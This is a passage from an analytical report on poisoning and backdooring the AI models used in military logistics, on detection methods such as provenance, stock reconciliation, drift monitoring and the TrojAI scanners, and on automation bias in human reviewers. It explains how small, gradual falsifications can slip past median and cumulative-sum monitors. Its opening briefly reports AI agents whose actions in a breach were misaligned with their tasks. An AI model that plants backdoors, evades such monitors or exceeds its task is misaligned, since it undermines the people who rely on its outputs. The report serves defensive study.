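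The breach is also hard to class as a confirmed hostile act because, although the intrusion was real, nobody seems to have intended it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' behaviour as misaligned with the tasks they had been given. The breach is stronger evidence of what an attacker could do than of what any state or criminal plans to do.

### Who has a motive, and who has access?

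States have the clearest motive to corrupt military logistics. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, West Point, 2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposes that the United States secretly poison its adversaries' military AI. He focuses on reconnaissance and targeting, but expects retaliation that could cause American logistics tools to give critical supplies a low priority. He also considers the United States especially exposed because it uses open-source, commercial and foreign data.

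Conti regards a compromised engineer inside the adversary's programme as the surest but riskiest route. His evidence that recruiting such an engineer is practical is weaker. He notes that over 90% of Chinese AI doctoral students who come to the United States stay there, but those who stay are not well placed to alter training data in a Chinese laboratory.

In *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Army Reserve captain Scott Pleasants argues that China, Russia and Iran all have reasons to attack American AI. The main precedent is a 2022 attack on Ukraine's power grid by Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit, which tripped circuit breakers during a missile strike. Sandworm had prepared for months, which shows that a state will work to gain hidden access to a system and save it for a useful moment. But Sandworm used the grid's control software directly and did not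 poison a model. Pleasants suggests that Chinese research on model poisoning is "plausibly underway", but this is an inference.

A state doesn't necessarily need an insider to corrupt the data. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes pressure to combine military intelligence with commercial and public data, because decision-support systems generally work better with more information. A foreign government could insert false data into any of these outside sources.

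Criminals mostly want money, and they can get it from ransomware and theft, whereas corrupting a forecast earns nothing by itself. The hacking group Helix, which targets transport companies among others, collected at least $10.6 million in ransoms between January and May 2026, according to MundoMarítimo. Truck News puts cargo-crime losses in the United States and Canada at nearly $725 million in one year, a rise of 60%. Thieves steal a transport company's login details, find out when valuable loads will move, and then pose as a legitimate carrier offering a low price. They also send AI-generated photos of broken-down trucks to explain why the goods are late.

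In these thefts the criminals deceive people, but if a company lets software choose the cheapest available carrier, the same false identity and low price could deceive the software. Criminals would also benefit from corrupting fraud-detection models. A supplier of counterfeit parts, for example, would like DLA's vendor-risk model to rate it as safe. Hershkovitz describes this kind of undetected advantage as the main criminal use of poisoning.

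Competitors have a plausible motive, though it is hard to document. A company could make a rival's deliveries look slow in a buyer's records so that the buyer's model would favour the company's own bid. Hershkovitz suggests that companies might work through contractors or compromised data vendors, but gives no logistics example. At DLA's average automated award of about $7,200, a supplier would have to win many extra orders to justify an elaborate attack, whereas putting a false delivery date in a quote would cost almost nothing. A company also has more to lose than an anonymous hacker if someone traces the fraud back to it.

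Insiders have the best access, though they may have the weakest motive on average. The attack on the simulated supermarket, for instance, required knowledge that an employee is far more likely to have than an outsider. Hershkovitz distinguishes angry employees, who tend to cause obvious damage, from employees recruited by a state or criminal group, who are more likely to plant something subtle. Recruited employees are more dangerous because they have an insider's access and their recruiter's patience and money.

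### The case for poisoning

Poisoning data can be very cheap. Researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of a large public dataset for about $60 by buying expired web addresses that the dataset still pointed to. That estimate doesn't include the work of making the false material effective, and it doesn't apply to closed military records. A far more expensive attack would still cost less than most missiles, though, and defenders would have to check all their data to find it.

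Such an attack is also easy to deny. Pleasants argues in Small Wars Journal that an AI inspection system that passes defective parts may look as if it has an ordinary software fault. A state can plant a backdoor in peacetime, without visibly attacking anyone, and leave it dormant until a war. Even discovery might help the attacker. Conti expects armies that lose confidence in their AI to return to slower human planning.

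The pump example shows why a hidden error can do more harm than an obvious attack. Suppose the real stock has just fallen to the reorder point of 300, but a false entry makes the recorded stock 150 pumps too high. At ten pumps a week, the order goes out 15 weeks late. The reserve of 40 pumps covers four of those weeks, and the Army has no pumps for the other 11. Suppose instead that ransomware blocks new orders for two weeks while the warehouse keeps issuing pumps. Everyone knows about the problem, and the order goes out two weeks late. The Army uses 20 pumps from the reserve and never runs out.

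### The case for ransomware, jamming and bombs

The result reverses if the ransomware stops the warehouse from shipping. Units then receive no pumps or any other parts from it for two weeks, however many are on the shelves. The attacker doesn't need to understand the forecasting model or wait for the Army to retrain it. A damaged crane or an idle port is also easy to observe, so the attacking commander can tell whether the attack worked and plan the next move accordingly.

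Someone who poisons a model may never find out. The false records have to enter the training data, the planted behaviour has to survive later updates, the trigger has to appear at the right time, and staff have to follow the bad recommendation. If each of these has a 50% chance, the attack works about once in 16 attempts:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

In his Lieber Institute article, Conti concedes that corrupting data would make errors more likely but would not guarantee them.

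Low odds matter less to an attacker who can try often. With 16 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is about 64%. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because a defender who found one would look for the others.

The more direct methods also have serious drawbacks. Bombing a port is an act of war. A ransomware victim knows about the attack and can start recovering. Jamming generally works only while the transmitter does, and an enemy can locate and destroy the transmitter.

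Poisoning is therefore the better choice for an attacker who already has access, needs to avoid blame and can wait. It works best against a scarce part with a long lead time, when nobody checks the records against the actual stock. Conventional methods are more reliable for an attacker who needs a port closed on a particular day or a criminal who needs to be paid this month. A state can use both, by planting errors before a war and bombing the port when the war starts.

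### China's military logistics

China is a useful test of both views because its military is adding AI to its supply system and relies heavily on civilian companies. *Good in principle, but China's new military AI logistics are themselves targets* (2026), an analysis in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's magazine, The Strategist, identifies several ways to disrupt that system. An intruder in the logistics software could corrupt schedules and delay movements across several units. Jamming could stop cargo drones without damaging them. Strikes on civilian ports, railways and truck fleets could disrupt supply as effectively as strikes on military targets, at less risk to the attacker, though they could escalate the war.

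Using civilian software and suppliers gives someone trying to poison the data or models more places to start. It may also make the logistics system harder to paralyse, because a bigger network has more spare trucks and warehouses. Chinese planners evidently hope so. Their military publications warn about cyberattacks and overdependence on data networks, so an attacker can't assume that they are unprepared. But China hasn't fought a war since 1979, and most of its major exercises assume that communications and civilian support will keep working.

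The Strategist also points out that China's predictive models learn from stable peacetime data. In a war, damaged roads and sudden changes in consumption could make their predictions wrong even if no adversary had tampered with them. This weakens the case for a backdoor set to activate on the first day of fighting. By then, commanders may have stopped using the model, or engineers may have retrained it.

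Errors planted earlier could last longer. If the automated system fails, Chinese units may have to fall back on manual planning and on stocks already stored near the expected fighting. Suppose a corrupted model had sent too much fuel to one depot and too little to another for the previous two years. The excess fuel would still be in the wrong depot after planners switched off the model and corrected the records, and they could not move it by rail if bombing had cut the line between the depots.

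## Can corrupted data and models be detected?

Software can detect some kinds of corruption well, especially changes to stored records and sudden jumps in the data. It is much worse at detecting a deliberately false record entered in the normal way, false data that shifts gradually, or a backdoor in a model that nobody has triggered. Every check compares a record or model with something else, so its value depends on whether the attacker could also corrupt what it is compared with.

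### Who supplied a record, and has it changed?

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and who changed it. It usually relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing one digit in the file produces a completely different code. To sign a record, the sender combines its hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that record.

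A valid digital signature shows who supplied a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record was true. Suppose a warehouse has 250 pumps and signs a stock record with that number. If an intruder later changes it to 400, the signature no longer matches and the software can reject the record. But if a clerk enters 400 before the warehouse signs, every later signature check succeeds. Likewise, the supplier who passed off Turkish-made parts as American could have signed every false certificate.

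In May 2025, security agencies in the United States and allied countries recommended signatures and provenance tracking in guidance hosted by IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*, a summary of the guidance, adds that organisations should sign the provenance database too. Otherwise an intruder could change both a delivery date and the record of who changed it. JD Supra's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* says buyers should also require vendors to verify the integrity of the data they supply. This helps when a vendor is careless, but it does little to stop one from deliberately supplying bad data.

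An attacker can also defeat a signature by changing the data just before it is signed. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* describes an attack that changes Wikipedia just before the site takes a scheduled copy, so that editors have no time to correct the text. A hash of that copy would show only that the false text had not changed since. A company that trains its model on month-end stock records would have the same problem if someone falsified them on the 30th.

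According to the same paper, signing models is probably not enough. Some developers train a new model on an existing model's answers, which can pass on corrupted behaviour even when the new model's file has a valid signature.

### Checks against stock, fuel and receipts

A false record is easier to find if it conflicts with a fact that the attacker doesn't control. For stock, the simplest comparison is:

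expected stock = last physical count + receipts since then − issues since then

If the last count was 300 pumps and the warehouse has since issued 50 and received none, it should hold 250, so a database entry of 400 is wrong by 150. A program can find this error instantly without anyone visiting the warehouse.

The attacker could add a false receipt for 150 pumps to make the numbers agree. But a real delivery should also leave a supplier's invoice, a carrier's delivery receipt and an entry in the gate log. The attacker would have to forge all of these or hope that nobody compares them, and a physical count would still find fewer pumps than the records list.

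Logistics staff can also check fuel records against tank levels. If a depot's records show that it issued 10,000 gallons but the level in its tank fell by only 6,000, someone may have inflated the demand figures. A faulty gauge or an unrecorded delivery could also explain the difference. These checks find both accidental and deliberate errors, but they don't show which are deliberate.

Comparing sources works only if they are independent. DLA is moving its data into one cloud platform, where two reports may agree because both draw on the same false entry. A gauge that sends its readings to that platform is also a less independent check than a person with a measuring stick.

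Nobody can count everything every day, so many warehouses count a sample. Suppose 10 of 1,000 stock records are false and staff count 100 items chosen at random. The chance that they find at least one false record is about:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If only the pump's record is false, the chance of detection falls to 10%. Random counts are therefore likely to catch widespread corruption but miss an attack on a single part's record. An army would do better to count its scarce, critical parts on a fixed schedule and use random samples for the rest.

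Some data cannot yet be checked against anything physical. If a supplier promises delivery in eight weeks, the buyer can compare the promise with the supplier's past deliveries but cannot disprove it until the eight weeks have passed.

### What the median can and can't ignore

A planner who has no independent source to check the data against can look for values that don't fit the others. Suppose a shop records weekly sales of 100, 102, 98, 101, 99 and 100, followed by a false 400. The mean is 143, so a forecast based on it would be 43% too high. The median, the middle value when the numbers are in order, is still 100.

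The median is a robust statistic, meaning that a few extreme values have little effect on it. It can also help identify the false entry. The median distance of these seven values from 100 is 1, while the false value, 400, is 300 away. A common rule flags any value whose distance is more than about five times the median distance, so it would easily flag this one.

A median would also have helped in the earlier example, where ten false deliveries lowered the average lead time. Most of the records were still true, so the median would have stayed close to 26 weeks if the genuine deliveries took similar times.

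An attacker can defeat the median by changing most of the values slightly. Suppose true sales in the last four weeks were 101, 99, 100 and 100, and someone subtracts 6 from each. The seven records are now:

100, 102, 98, 95, 93, 94, 94

The median falls to 95, while the mean falls only to 96.6, so the robust statistic is now the worse of the two. The rule for flagging values also fails. The median distance from 95 is 2, which puts the limit at about 10, and no value is that far from 95. The farthest is 102, which is genuine.

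Three false values out of seven can't push the median outside the range of the genuine values, but four can move it anywhere. An attacker who controls a shop's sales feed for four weeks would therefore control a median of seven weekly sales figures.

Robustness also has a drawback when nobody is attacking. If the 400 were real demand from the first week of a war, the median would not reflect the surge until the fourth week. A planner who uses the median to guard against false surges needs another way to recognise real ones.

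### Slow changes and the time to detection

Drift monitoring looks for gradual change, either in the data or in how well a model predicts it. One method is a cumulative sum, which adds up small differences that would be unremarkable individually. For falling sales, it could be:

running total = the larger of 0 and (last week's total + expected sales − actual sales − 2)

Subtracting 2 from each week's shortfall allows for ordinary variation. Suppose expected sales are 100 and the alarm sounds when the running total exceeds 10. False figures of 95, 93 and 94 raise the total to 3, 8 and then 12, so the alarm sounds in the third week of false figures, although no single figure looked strange.

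If the attacker subtracts only 3 sales a week, the total rises by about 1 a week and the alarm takes about ten weeks to go off. By then the attacker has hidden around 30 sales, compared with 18 over three weeks with the larger cut. A cut of 2 or less might never set off the alarm. The shop could lower the level that triggers it, but then ordinary bad weeks would set it off more often.

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, studied this trade-off in a simulated inventory problem. They compared a stealthy attack with one that only limited the size of each change. Both did similar damage to the stock-control program's performance, but the stealthy attack took roughly three times as long to detect. If the harm builds up steadily, a company would suffer about three times as much before detecting the stealthy attack.

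The paper also uses a standard result for the shortest average delay that a detector can achieve when false alarms are rare:

delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / I

In the formula, I is the average amount of evidence of an attack that each new observation provides. An attacker who halves I doubles the detection delay. Defenders can reduce false alarms from one every 100 days to one every 1,000 days while lengthening the delay by only about half.

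The result is limited partly because one of the two detectors was given the attacker's strategy, which a real company would not have. The attacker also changed the orders after the program had chosen them, rather than feeding it false data. The program couldn't observe the changed orders, but a buyer could find the changes the same day by comparing each order with the supplier's confirmation.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* points out that drift monitoring is a weak defence against backdoors, because there may be no drift to measure until the trigger appears. Naveiro's attacker got past a similar monitor by making the false sales figures decline gradually.

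### A layered defence for forecasts

Several checks can work together. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that screens the readings fed into a forecasting model, repairs suspicious ones and separately searches equipment logs for signs of attack. They tested the screening and repair on three sets of hourly electricity data, so the results are only indirect evidence about logistics.

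Six small programs examine different features of the data, such as the time of day and how well the model predicts readings it has already received. A seventh combines their outputs to accept or reject the readings. The system's F1 score combines the share of attacks it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. The best version scored above 0.91 against both attacks on all three datasets. Other versions scored as low as 0.78, and a commercial forecasting service's anomaly detector never scored above 0.32.

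Attacked samples would be much rarer in practice than in the test, where half the samples were false. In one comparison, the best version of the detector found 96.2% of attacked samples and wrongly rejected 2.2% of clean ones. If an attacker altered one sample in 1,000, the detector would raise about 96 correct alarms and 2,200 false ones per 100,000 samples, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. Both attacks in the test came from earlier research, and Shi and colleagues report no test against an attack designed to evade their detector.

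The repair step smooths suspicious readings, using a similar stretch of the same customer's clean history as a guide. It reduced the error in the readings by 35% to 83%. But in all six tests the repaired readings still had an average error above 1.5 on the paper's scale, where replacing every reading with the true average would give an error of 1. A few nearly flat stretches of data may have inflated these averages, especially in one dataset where the errors were enormous, but the readings were at best partly repaired.

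Repair was also weakest during rare events, when planners would need it most. In a separate test, it reduced the error by 61.8% in normal conditions but by only 29.4% during rare events. It attempted to repair only 55% of the samples rejected during these events, because it couldn't find a close enough match for the others, and it made the forecast noticeably worse in almost 10% of the cases it did repair. When no clean history existed, the system repeated recent values.

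Wars are rare, and many spare parts have little history. Each sample in the study contained 256 hourly readings, or less than 11 days of data. Collecting 256 readings for a pump with weekly records would take almost five years, or 64 years if the Army recorded demand only when it placed its four orders a year.

The researchers tested the log search on a simulated power grid, using an AI agent, Claude Code. Given some examples, the agent found 14 of 18 attacks and raised five false alerts in 30 days, while fixed rules found 11 attacks and raised eight false alerts. The agent found all seven attacks that sent malicious commands but only two of the four that manipulated measurements, which are the most similar to a false stock count. It chose from a list of four known types of attack, so the results don't show how it would handle a new type.

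### What does the guarantee of detection promise?

False records that get past the live checks may later become training data. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* claims that any effective poisoning of a dataset is detectable, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. The proposed test runs reasonably fast, while the running time of an earlier method with a guarantee could grow exponentially with the size of the dataset.

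The guarantee assumes that clean data is exchangeable, meaning that every order of the records is equally likely. This is reasonable for a collection of photographs and roughly true of the shop's six genuine sales figures. But it fails for heating fuel, because demand is much more likely to go from 50 to 100 to 200 gallons as winter approaches than the reverse. It can also fail for lead times, which change when a factory closes or a war starts. A planner could remove the known seasonal pattern before applying the test, but the guarantee would then depend on removing it correctly.

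The data source must also have been clean at some point. That is a big assumption for ten years of procurement records, some of which came from suppliers who had a reason to lie. If the records contained false delivery dates from the beginning, there is no clean period to compare them with.

Even if both conditions hold, the paper guarantees only that the test does better than guessing. A test that was right 51% of the time would meet that guarantee and be almost useless to a logistics agency. In experiments, the test did much better than guaranteed, and its results were close to those of the best existing method. On a set of traffic-sign pictures, it missed 1.2% more of the poisoning than that method but raised 0.4% fewer false alarms. These results are encouraging for image datasets, but they don't show that the guarantee applies to demand records. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker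 who changes the training software instead of the data.

### Searching finished models for backdoors

An organisation that downloads a model usually can't inspect the data it was trained on, so it has to examine the model itself. The largest public test of this approach was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams built detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives the results.

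The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's parameters without running it, which is fast but becomes less effective as models get larger. Trigger inversion searches for an input that causes suspicious behaviour. It needs much more computing power but was arguably more successful.

The table shows the best scores for trigger inversion in 17 rounds of testing. Each score is the chance that the detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

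| Task of the tested models | Rounds | Best score in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 5 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Analysing text | 5 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Finding objects in images | 2 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Acting in a simple simulated world | 2 | 1.00 |
| Detecting Android malware | 1 | 0.99 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Generating text (large language models) | 1 | 1.00 |

These are good results, but the table leaves out rounds in which trigger inversion did poorly or nobody used it successfully. None of the rounds involved demand forecasts, and Reese and colleagues found that a detector for one kind of model often failed on another. *TimeGuard* (2026) proposes a defence for forecasting models, which is probably a better starting point for a system like DLA's.

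The perfect score for language models has the most caveats. The models had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models today. Their backdoors produced fixed text, and the winning detector searched for such text. A backdoor that reduced every lead time by a third would produce a different answer each time, so that method might well miss it.

In the official test, every trigger also worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later assembled 12 language models with less reliable triggers and ran the four best detectors on them. The results varied widely, and the worst were roughly equivalent to guessing. In an earlier test on smaller text models, however, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's score only slightly. The result for the 12 language models is still a concern for logistics, because an attacker who can repeat the trigger may be satisfied if it works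 half the time.

Reese and colleagues list larger models, advanced reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that TrojAI did not cover. They also found that clean models can learn false shortcuts that look like backdoors. For example, a forecasting model might learn that orders from one base always precede a surge, because that happened twice in its training data. A detector could mistake this shortcut for a planted backdoor, but the planner would still want to know about it.

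A later scanner from Microsoft found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the paper concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model. The scanner also doesn't check the software around the model, so it would not detect the altered chat templates.

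*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that correctly identified four of five backdoored models. It rated the fifth "suspicious", but it gave all 17 clean models the same rating. An agency relying on this scanner would have had to reject all 22 models to keep out the fifth backdoored one.

A scanner may still give an investigator a useful lead without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". Its method produced phrases about being deployed, none of which activated the backdoor. If a scan similarly hinted that a model treats one stock number strangely, a logistics agency would know to test the model more carefully on that item.

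### Recovering a clean model

People may be unable to remove a backdoor even after they find it. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, because a repaired model may keep part of the planted behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that specialised training improved removal in the tested models, even when the trigger was unknown, but that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. Hershkovitz considers the available repair methods immature and costly.

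Replacing the model is usually safer than repairing it. An organisation can keep known-good copies of its models, data, templates and other software where ordinary users can't change them. If it stores hashes of those copies separately, it can check that nobody has altered them. A hash can't rebuild a lost file, so the organisation needs both. A clean original also helps with detection, since TrojAI found that a backdoor was much easier to identify when the altered model was compared with its source.

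Before relying on a known-good copy of a model, an agency needs evidence that the copy is clean. Suppose false delivery dates begin entering the procurement history in March, DLA retrains its lead-time model in July, and the first late order causes a shortage the following January. A copy of the model from August would already be corrupted. A copy from June would be clean, but the false records from March onwards would still be in the database and would corrupt the model again at the next retraining, so DLA would have to correct the data first.

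The agency could check old delivery dates against carriers' receipts, starting with the supplier it suspects. Provenance records would let it find every entry from that supplier or user account, so it wouldn't have to discard everyone else's. Shi and colleagues describe a system that gives each set of readings an identifier and attaches it to the resulting forecast, repair and purchase decision. In logistics, a similar record would show which orders were based on a false reading, so that planners could cancel or redirect them.

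Meanwhile, the agency still has to order pumps. It could return to its old lead times and a simple demand forecast. By Bella's figures, this might reduce accuracy only a little, because repeating past demand was slightly more accurate than DLA's published forecast. But the agency would need to check the past demand figures too. Hershkovitz recommends that organisations assume some poisoning will occur and prepare procedures for working when they can't be sure of their data.

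The hardest decision is how far back to go. If the fault is visible, such as a lead time of 8 weeks for a part that takes 26, engineers can test the middle archived copy, then the middle of whichever half contains the change. With 52 weekly copies, they would find the first copy that shows the fault in about six tests. The false data may have started months earlier, because false records can accumulate for that long before they change the estimate enough to notice.

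Going back further is safer but discards more data. If a model learns from ten years of history, discarding an extra year removes about a tenth of the data, and the most recent data is usually the most useful for understanding current suppliers. Searching through old copies doesn't work for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because every copy behaves normally when engineers test it. The agency would then have to retrain from records it can verify, and it may have far fewer of them.

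## Would a human reviewer notice?

If software can't distinguish a false record from a true one, an organisation may rely on a person to spot the mistake. People catch errors that software misses, but they also approve wrong recommendations and reject correct ones. Whether a reviewer helps depends largely on what they can check and how much time they have.

### The Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and came from a chatbot, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on four anonymous sources.

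*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to help write up the answer in the military's usual report format. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

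At least two people or groups could have stopped the claim earlier. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the analyst did not detect the error and that commanders treated the report as accurate. The report's familiar format probably made commanders more likely to trust it, because they could reasonably assume that an analyst had checked a standard report against the evidence.

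The published accounts don't explain who ordered the closer look or why. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst with the discovery, but the other accounts describe that analyst as the person who used the chatbot. A standing procedure may have required someone to examine the evidence before a boarding, in which case the safeguard worked, though very late, or the military may just have been lucky that an official had doubts. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

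CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment.

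The case may not be unusual. One source told CNN that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, and some officials said that rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to work faster (The Indian Express, *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*). Officials also said that the government has no single standard for checking its AI tools' output.

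This was an ordinary AI error, with no known adversary involved. It shows that a false claim about cargo can pass through several people and quickly set off a military operation. An attack might have been harder to stop. The officials found the mistake by going back to the underlying intelligence, but if someone had falsified the manifest itself, the same check could have seemed to confirm the claim.

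The drama of the decision probably helped too. Senior officials are likely to notice a decision to board a Chinese ship during a war, but not an order for 20 extra hydraulic pumps.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The analyst who accepted the chatbot's claim about the ship made an error of commission.

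Errors of omission are a particular problem in stock control. In the earlier example, a false count of 400 pumps led the software to recommend no order for ten weeks. Requiring a person to approve every order would not help, because there would be no order to approve. The planner would need some other reason to look at the pumps. Reviewing orders is therefore a better defence against an attacker who wants the Army to buy too much than against one who wants it to run out.

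Automation bias can be deadly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to three deaths. Human errors also contributed, and established practice favoured the automated settings.

The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious would therefore help them catch bad advice but also make them reject more good advice.

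### Why plausible errors get through

Almost anyone would question an order for 10,000 pumps for a unit that uses ten a week, because it would last about 19 years, but an order for 150 pumps instead of 130 would look normal.

Gradual changes are harder still to notice because people tend to compare a number with the previous one. Suppose someone falsifies demand records so that the forecast falls by 2% a month. Each forecast looks much like the last, but after a year the total fall is:

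1 − 0.98^12 ≈ 22%

A planner would easily see the fall by comparing the forecast with the one from the same month a year earlier, but probably wouldn't see it by comparing the forecast only with last month's.

Human reviewers are more likely to miss a false recommendation when the system is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, because checking a system that is nearly always right seems like a waste of time. If one recommendation in 1,000 is false and a planner reviews 40 a day, the planner will see a false one about every five working weeks. An attacker who corrupts the data for a single part barely changes the system's overall accuracy, so the planner will trust it almost as much as before.

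### Friend or enemy aircraft?

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct. Some rounds had no recommendation, for comparison.

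The participants changed their answers after 23% of recommendations, but this figure understates how persuasive the advice was. Half the recommendations were wrong, regardless of what the participant had answered, so about half would have contradicted the first answer. If people rarely changed an answer that the advice supported, they must have changed nearly half of the answers it contradicted.

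However, changing an answer isn't necessarily an error, because the advice may be correct. The participants also had good reason to doubt themselves. In practice rounds without time pressure, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing. A planner who has ordered the same part for ten years should have more confidence in their first judgment.

People with a moderate amount of AI knowledge and experience were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but not its limits. An introductory course could therefore make a logistics officer more trusting of AI, though the differences between groups are modest.

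Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table gives the average share of decisions in which each group changed its answer, and its accuracy in the practice rounds.

| | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
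| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer, overall | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Changed answer, adviser described as well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer, adviser described as still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

Elsewhere the paper gives higher overall rates of 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets. By either measure, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

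Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in the advice matched the adviser's reliability more closely. They think military education may be part of the reason but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, and the survey of the public dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task, with about 1.25 more correct practice answers, but that probably explains only a small part of the difference. In the original survey, each extra correct practice answer reduced switching after AI advice by only about one percentage point.

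Neither group trusted the AI adviser much more than the human one. Much of the apparent automation bias here may be ordinary deference to a colleague's advice. If so, replacing the AI with a human assistant who reads the same false records would not make a reviewer much more careful.

Identifying aircraft in seconds is very different from planning stock, so the findings of these experiments may not all apply to logistics. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Stop Saying "AI"*, arguing that criticisms of one kind of military AI don't always apply to another. A planner may have hours instead of seconds, but may also have hundreds of items to review and wait months to learn whether a decision was right. The participants had to give their own answer before seeing the advice. Someone who sees the software's recommendation first never has to form an independent judgment,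 so automation bias could be stronger in everyday work.

Research on chatbots is closer to the ship case. Defense One (2026) describes a January study from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A February paper from Princeton found that chatbots' tendency to agree with their users gives people false confidence. These findings are probably more relevant to Ask Chief, the Army's chatbot for maintenance and supply, than the aircraft experiments are. A commander who suspects that slow repairs are causing a shortage might ask a question that assumes this and receive an answer that agrees.

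### Would a confidence score or an explanation help?

Software could warn a reviewer by showing a confidence level for each recommendation. The cadets responded to a simple version of this, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. But that adviser was wrong as often as the one still in testing, so the label didn't indicate whether to accept a particular recommendation.

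Kahn and colleagues treat this response as a sign of good judgment, and outside an experiment it usually would be, because a well-tested system tends to be more accurate. But corruption can make the label misleading, because the model will still have an excellent test record if someone falsifies a stock count after the tests.

A confidence score for each recommendation can also mislead, because the model calculates it from the same data. Suppose five deliveries of the pump took 20, 24, 26, 28 and 32 weeks. The average is 26 weeks, with a standard error of about two weeks. If an attacker replaces these records with deliveries of 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 weeks, the average falls to 8 weeks and the standard error to about 0.3. The estimate is now wrong by 18 weeks, but a score based on the standard error would show much higher confidence.

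The confidence score would be more useful if the false records disagreed with the genuine ones. Adding one 8-week delivery to the original five would widen the range and might prompt a planner to investigate. Confidence scores may therefore expose a clumsy attack or a typing error, but make false records more convincing when they agree with the genuine ones.

An explanation of the recommendation may not expose false data either. With the false stock count, the explanation for not ordering might be that 400 pumps are in stock and the reorder point is 300. That reasoning is correct, so a planner who checks only the reasoning will approve the recommendation. The explanation does at least show which number to check. But an attacker who has tampered with the model or the software around it may have changed the explanation too.

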